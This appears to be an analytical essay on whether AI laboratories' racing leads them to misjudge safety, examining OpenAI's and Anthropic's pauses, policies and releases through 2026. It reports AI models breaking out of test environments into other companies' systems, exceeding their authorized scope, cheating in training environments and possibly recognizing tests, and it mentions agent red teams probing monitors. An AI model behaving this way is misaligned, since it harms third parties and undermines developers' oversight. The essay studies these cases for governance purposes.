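Competition between developers with unbiased beliefs would also explain the shorter tests, and so would a wish to avoid bad news. OpenAI could find out how much the short tests miss by running both the long and short tests on the same model. If the long tests found additional dangers, OpenAI's forecasts from before the tests would show whether it had knowingly accepted that risk.

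### Safety rules that depend on rivals

A clause in OpenAI's revised framework of April 2025 allows the company to lower its requirements for a dangerous capability if another developer releases a system with that capability and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that lower requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism.

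The clause makes sense for misuse if criminals can get the same help from a rival's unguarded model, because OpenAI's refusals then do little to stop them. It does not make sense for accidents with OpenAI's own model, because OpenAI's safeguards still reduce that risk when a rival is reckless. Suppose a rival's model has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and OpenAI's has a 1% chance with strict safeguards and a 3% chance with loose ones. If the two risks are independent, loosening the safeguards raises the total from 10.9% to 12.7%. That increase of 1.8 percentage points is almost as large as the 2 points it would be without the rival, even though it looks small next to the rival's 10%.

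A bias about rivals could also lead laboratories that follow the clause to keep lowering their safeguards. Suppose two laboratories follow it, with safeguards that score 90 and 80 out of 100. If the first judges the second correctly, it may drop to 81, and the second then has no weaker rival to justify lowering its own safeguards. But if each underrates the other by 5 points, the first estimates the second's score at 75 and drops to 76. The second then estimates the first's score at 71 and drops to 72, and the pattern continues. The condition about overall risk would have to stop it, although each step might seem too small to matter. OpenAI's promise to share information that validates its comparison would help, because the rival could correct the comparison.

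Anthropic went further in February 2026, when version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dropped the company's original commitment, described in GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, to pause if its safety measures fell behind its models' capabilities. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others continued, the least careful companies would determine how fast the field moved, and the more responsible ones could no longer do safety research. An executive told Time, in a remark quoted by Semafor, that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

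This argument assumes that the developer that pauses is one of the responsible ones. If Anthropic really is safer than its rivals, its saviour premium is justified. But any laboratory that believed itself safer could make the same argument, and they can't all be safer than their rivals. In Gan's model, where the laboratories are equally dangerous, one laboratory's restraint still lowers the total risk. Anthropic also acknowledged that the situation it described had not yet arisen. It therefore changed its rules because of a forecast about its rivals, which could be wrong.

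The new policy still commits Anthropic to delay in two situations involving "highly capable" models, roughly those that could double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong case that its own is safe, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that all relevant competitors can make such a case, it will delay until it matches them. When it is unsure about its competitors, neither commitment applies.

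Modestly overestimating its rivals could therefore release Anthropic from the first commitment. Suppose Anthropic must delay only if it is 90% confident that none of three competitors will catch up soon. If each has a 3% chance of doing so, independently of the others, Anthropic can be 91% confident and must delay. If it overestimates each chance at 5%, its confidence falls to 86% and it does not have to delay.

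In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought that appropriate (Anthropic, 2026). It kept the appendix on competitors in version 3.4 of its rules, published in July. The rules therefore allow a unilateral pause but no longer require one, and the companies' behavior that summer is better evidence than the rules of what they would do.

### OpenAI's August pause and the release of Astra

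On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The models had also broken into four other services, according to Fortune (2026). On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out, based on its own tests, that an unreleased model called Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). A model at that level can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help.

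For two weeks, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, on the latest models it meant to release. It also held back its largest planned training run and any Astra work that did not meet stricter security rules. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes "great cost and delays to frontier research" and estimates that the new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed for the work being monitored.

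The slowdown was short. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September it rated Astra as Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release. It began releasing the model on 3 September, 27 days after first warning about it. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, so OpenAI accepted some disruption for its customers too.

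OpenAI and Anthropic were competing closely. OpenAI claimed that Astra surpassed Anthropic's most advanced models, and Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) described OpenAI as trying to regain the initiative. Willison's *GPT‑6 Astra* (2026) noted that Astra cost the same as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and called it a clear competitor.

The pause counts against the idea that OpenAI ignored evidence. It is consistent with an unbiased race, because the warning concerned OpenAI's own systems. In the earlier example with a preemption threshold of 28.6, a developer that lowered its estimate of its own p from 0.7 to about 0.57 would raise its threshold to about 57. The threshold would rise just as far if lawsuits and lost customers doubled I from 20 to 40, even if the developer had learned nothing about safety, so an outside observer could not tell concern about safety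 from concern about liability.

The case for releasing Astra rested on tests, and most of the published results were good. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests that tried to get around its cyber restrictions, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In a test modeled on the July incident, Sol tried to reach forbidden targets 56% of the time and Astra never did.

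However, a model that fails less often can still be more dangerous if its failures are worse. Astra failed 8.5% of the time on the first test, against 41% for Sol. This lower rate outweighs the greater danger only if a failure by Astra does less than about 4.8 times as much harm as one by Sol. OpenAI's other safeguards would also catch some failures. But the company had just moved Astra into a higher danger category than Sol, so the comparison with Sol can't show that the remaining risk was acceptable.

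The perfect score also does not rule out occasional misbehavior. If OpenAI had run 100 such tests, a model with a 1% chance of misbehaving on each would have had a 37% chance of passing them all. On 9 September, six days after the release began, OpenAI updated its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to warn that an absence of observed failures did not establish reliability in other settings. It also told readers to consider signs that the model could recognize tests.

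The day before, Friar (2026), in *The Work Now Within Reach*, a post on OpenAI's website, had called Astra the world's most "intelligent and aligned model". *Path to Astra* had claimed only that Astra was the company's own most aligned model, and supported this by comparing it with Sol. Friar's claim expresses the kind of belief that creates a saviour premium, but it appeared in a promotional post, so it shows little about what the people who approved the release believed.

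OpenAI seems to have underestimated its own progress. In April 2025 it expected to update its framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. On 18 August 2026, eleven days after warning that Astra might have reached that level, OpenAI was still promising an update. Expert forecasts of AI progress have erred in the same direction. However, OpenAI may have foreseen the problem and put off the work.

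It is harder to tell whether OpenAI misjudged Anthropic, which had also paused some training that summer. Anthropic did not announce its pause until 31 August, three days after OpenAI restarted its largest run. If OpenAI hadn't heard about the pause privately, it may have restarted while believing, out of ignorance rather than bias, that its main rival was training at full speed. OpenAI's internal estimates of Anthropic's schedule would show whether the belief was reasonable and whether it affected the date.

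### A second pause and a shelved model

In September, after the large run had restarted, an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days and resumed on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents attack its research environment. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape isolation and reach the live internet. OpenAI said it found no route that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors.

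NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* reported that OpenAI no longer allowed internet access during the training of its frontier models. Two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems.

These findings are the best public evidence that OpenAI had overestimated its security. In August it judged its research environment secure enough to restart its largest run, and within weeks it found more ways out of that environment. The September failure may not have involved that run, but it suggests that two weeks of repairs had not been enough. The planning fallacy could produce the same pattern if staff focused on the faults they already knew about.

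An unbiased company could have made the same decision if it expected a few more failures and considered them tolerable. Public incidents also can't show how often a company is too cautious. If OpenAI had kept the run on hold for an unnecessary month, nobody outside would have noticed. Errors on record will therefore mostly be errors of optimism, even at a company that errs equally often in both directions. A written estimate from 28 August of the chance of another escape would help show whether OpenAI was biased. An estimate of 30% would suggest that it knowingly accepted the risk, while 1% would suggest that it overrated its repairs.

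On 28 September OpenAI stopped the rollout of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI's researchers had raised safety concerns, and that the company said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorized behavior. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had planned to release the model publicly in October and that it did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests.

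Within a month, OpenAI released a model that did well on its tests and shelved one that did badly, as we would expect if it were acting on evidence. But OpenAI also had less to lose by holding back GPT-6.1 than by holding back Astra, because it already had a leading model on the market. In the example with a preemption threshold of 28.6, suppose a first release is worth 50 and an upgrade soon afterwards is worth only 20. An unbiased developer would release the first and hold back the second, even if both were equally safe. To separate the two explanations, investigators would need OpenAI's estimates of the revenue it gave up and of how likely each model was to misbehave.

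### Anthropic's halted evaluations and training

The events that led to Anthropic's summer pause began when its rival OpenAI disclosed an incident. Two days later, on 23 July, Anthropic started reviewing its own evaluation records, according to a letter to the company from Rep. Casar's office. KTVU reported that the review covered 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had broken into three organizations. The earliest case dated from April, so it had gone unnoticed for about three months.

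Anthropic then stopped outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models, briefly stopped internal ones, and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that most of this training had resumed by 31 August, but some high-risk environments stayed closed until staff could review them. Anthropic didn't dismiss OpenAI's disclosure as a competitor's exaggeration, perhaps because OpenAI was admitting its own failure and had little to gain by inventing it.

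Anthropic had the records, but it could easily have missed the incidents for three months without ignoring evidence, because it generally reviewed only a sample of test records. If it had checked a random 1% of the 141,000 runs, it would have had only a 3% chance of catching at least one of three incidents, and with a 10% sample, a 27% chance. Deciding to check so few runs is harder to excuse if Anthropic already had reason to expect such behavior.

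In the same August post, Anthropic traced the incidents partly to flaws in its training environments that rewarded cheating, a problem it had been fighting since before the summer. In February it had discarded three days of training after seeing signs of cheating. In April it froze changes to its main training environments for about a month, and in that time it flagged more than 10% of those environments for problems. In a separate effort that spring, it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. Each time, the company acted on warnings before any of the incidents became public.

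Anthropic also admitted that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed its automated monitors' flags as false alarms, which left flawed environments in use for longer. These reviewers resemble the developer in Rabin and Schrag's model who misreads failed tests as passes. But dismissing flags can be reasonable if most of them are false. If 90 of every 100 flags were false alarms, a reviewer who dismissed all 100 would be right 90 times but miss ten real problems.

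Anthropic could check for bias by having other staff review a sample of old flags without knowing the original verdicts. If the first reviewers wrongly dismissed many real problems but wrongly confirmed few false ones, they were biased towards "safe" verdicts. If the wrong dismissals became more common before deadlines, pressure from the race would be a likely cause.

Two disclosures show how a company can overrate its safety without anyone holding an unreasonable belief. Anthropic later wrote that its audits before release "did not warn us" that its models could misbehave so severely. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month gap in one of the company's main safeguards. Anyone at Anthropic who didn't know about the gap would have rated its protections too highly. Anthropic's risk report also raised its estimate of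 the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low".

### Anthropic's delay in November

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic announced another delay, this time in advance and lasting six weeks. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reported that the company had put off the first stage of training its next model until at least January. Scripps News, in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that it had also paused the general release of new advanced models. Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future ones.

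Anthropic delayed training a more powerful model because it wanted a higher standard of safety first. Dario Amodei said that no incident had caused the delay. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), the company had moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and related work, and more than 100 other employees were to follow. Smaller research projects continued, and Amodei warned that the delay would last longer if security had not improved enough by January.

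A developer that ignored evidence, or assumed that its rivals made restraint pointless, would probably not have made this decision. Amodei still argued that stopping AI development altogether was infeasible and that authoritarian states must not build the technology first. He seems to have thought that Anthropic could wait six weeks but not indefinitely. This fits a race without biased beliefs in which the company had some time to spare, but it also fits one in which the company overrated its lead. That mistake would make the race safer, as it does in the model by Armstrong and colleagues.

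The delay may also have cost less than it seemed. Amodei called the delays "costly", but Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that the company's shares jumped on the news. Anthropic had gone public eleven days earlier and was worth around $1.3 trillion, so a 1% rise would have added about $13 billion. Investors may have thought the delay protected the company from an expensive accident. But one day's share price is weak evidence, and managers couldn't have been sure how the market would react.

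Within hours, OpenAI's leaders published a statement proposing flexible limits on how far superintelligence could surpass humans. A developer gives up much less by proposing limits than by delaying a training run. If Anthropic had hoped its example would lead OpenAI to delay training too, a record of that forecast would show whether it had misjudged its rival. If it had expected OpenAI to carry on, the delay would be stronger evidence that it was willing to slow down alone.

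### How much the pauses count

Warnings can slow a race, so the claim that they never do is false if taken literally. OpenAI's two training pauses covered about 25 of the 72 days between its disclosure in July and the end of the second pause on 1 October. Anthropic paused some training during the same summer and delayed its next model in November. Both companies slowed down after incidents much smaller than the warning shots that Tan expected would not cause a slowdown by themselves.

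The obvious reply is that the pauses were short, and even a developer in an all-out race can pause briefly at little risk, because a rival is unlikely to overtake it in that time. In the first invented example, a laboratory should release at once if its rival has more than about a 52% chance of releasing within three months. At that threshold rate, the rival would have only an 11% chance of releasing within two weeks, and a two-week pause would be worthwhile if it raised p from 0.90 to just 0.91. A laboratory could therefore refuse to wait three months but agree to wait two weeks without changing its view of the race.

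A pause may also fail to slow the race if the company trains faster afterwards to catch up, or if it had already planned to spend those weeks on other work. OpenAI and Anthropic both continued smaller projects during their pauses. OpenAI said it delayed parts of Astra's development and release, but outsiders cannot tell by how much without the original launch date.

Another explanation for the pauses in July and August is that the companies were protecting themselves. An AI model that breaks into other companies' systems exposes its maker to lawsuits and regulation, and weak security makes the model easier to steal. Self-protection explains the pauses well. If it is the whole explanation, laboratories will respond to accidents that hurt them and neglect dangers that fall on everyone, as they do in theoretical models of the race where a catastrophe harms everyone.

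Several decisions fit this reply less well, since they show that a laboratory doesn't always need a public accident before it slows down. Anthropic's work in February and April came before the incidents were public, and no accident preceded its November delay. OpenAI restricted work on Astra in August because of test results, and its reported reason for shelving GPT-6.1 was also behavior in tests. Self-interest could still have played a part in each case, since cheating makes a model less useful and a reputation for safety attracts customers.

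Meta's case is harder to assess because so little is public. KTVU reports that on 5 August Meta's Muse model broke into another company's systems after a testing error gave it internet access. In September, according to ETV Bharat, Mark Zuckerberg cited Meta's delay of a Muse model over safety and security concerns, while implying that the industry did not need to slow down. He may have been right that Meta could fix its own problem. He may also have overrated Meta's ability to control its models, or not wanted rules that would hold back a company trying to catch up. The length of the delay and Meta's reasons for ending it would be better evidence than his remark.

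Laboratories can also respond only to warnings they hear about. Google disclosed in September that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May, but only after the Wall Street Journal asked about it. Anthropic began looking for similar failures two days after OpenAI's disclosure in July. If Google had disclosed the break-ins in May, its rivals might have checked their own records two months earlier.

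### Records that could separate the explanations

Outsiders see the release date, the published tests and any later accident. To identify bias, they would also need to know what a company believed before it decided whether to release. The table lists records that could help, if the companies kept them.

| Decision | Record to examine | What would point to an unbiased race | What would point to bias |
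|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's shorter tests, 2025 | Forecasts of what longer tests would find | Staff expected to miss some dangers and accepted this | Staff expected to miss almost nothing, and longer tests found a lot |
| OpenAI's restart on 28 August | Estimated chance of another escape | A substantial chance | A chance close to zero |
| Astra's release | Forecasts of rivals' release dates | Errors in both directions | Rivals repeatedly released later than forecast |
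| Flags dismissed at Anthropic | A second review by people who do not know the first verdict | Errors in both directions | Mostly real problems dismissed as false alarms |
| Anthropic's November delay | Estimates of its lead and of rivals' reactions | Estimates that fit what it knew | A larger lead than its evidence supported |

Some of these records should already exist. OpenAI's framework requires a report on each covered model's capabilities and, if the model is dangerous, a second report on its safeguards. A group of safety leaders then makes a recommendation, which the company's leadership can reject. If the group advised waiting and the company's leadership released the model anyway, the cause was probably incentives or values, unless the leadership disputed the evidence. If the group confidently recommended release and the safeguards then failed, the cause was more likely overconfidence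 or missing information.

Anthropic's policy could produce an even more useful document. If the company judges the risk from the whole industry to be high and justifies going ahead partly by comparing itself with its rivals, it must write down how its capabilities and safeguards compare with theirs and explain how the comparison affected its decision. The company would then have recorded its estimates of p_self and p_rival, at least in words, and independent testers could check whether it had ranked itself too highly.

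People may write less candidly if they expect a court or regulator to read their forecasts. A company could give dated estimates to an outside body, which would keep them sealed until it could compare them with the outcomes. The company would have to do this before every major release and every restart, including those that later go well. Otherwise the sealed estimates would have the same flaw as the public record, which includes accidents but omits the times when a laboratory waited longer than it needed to.
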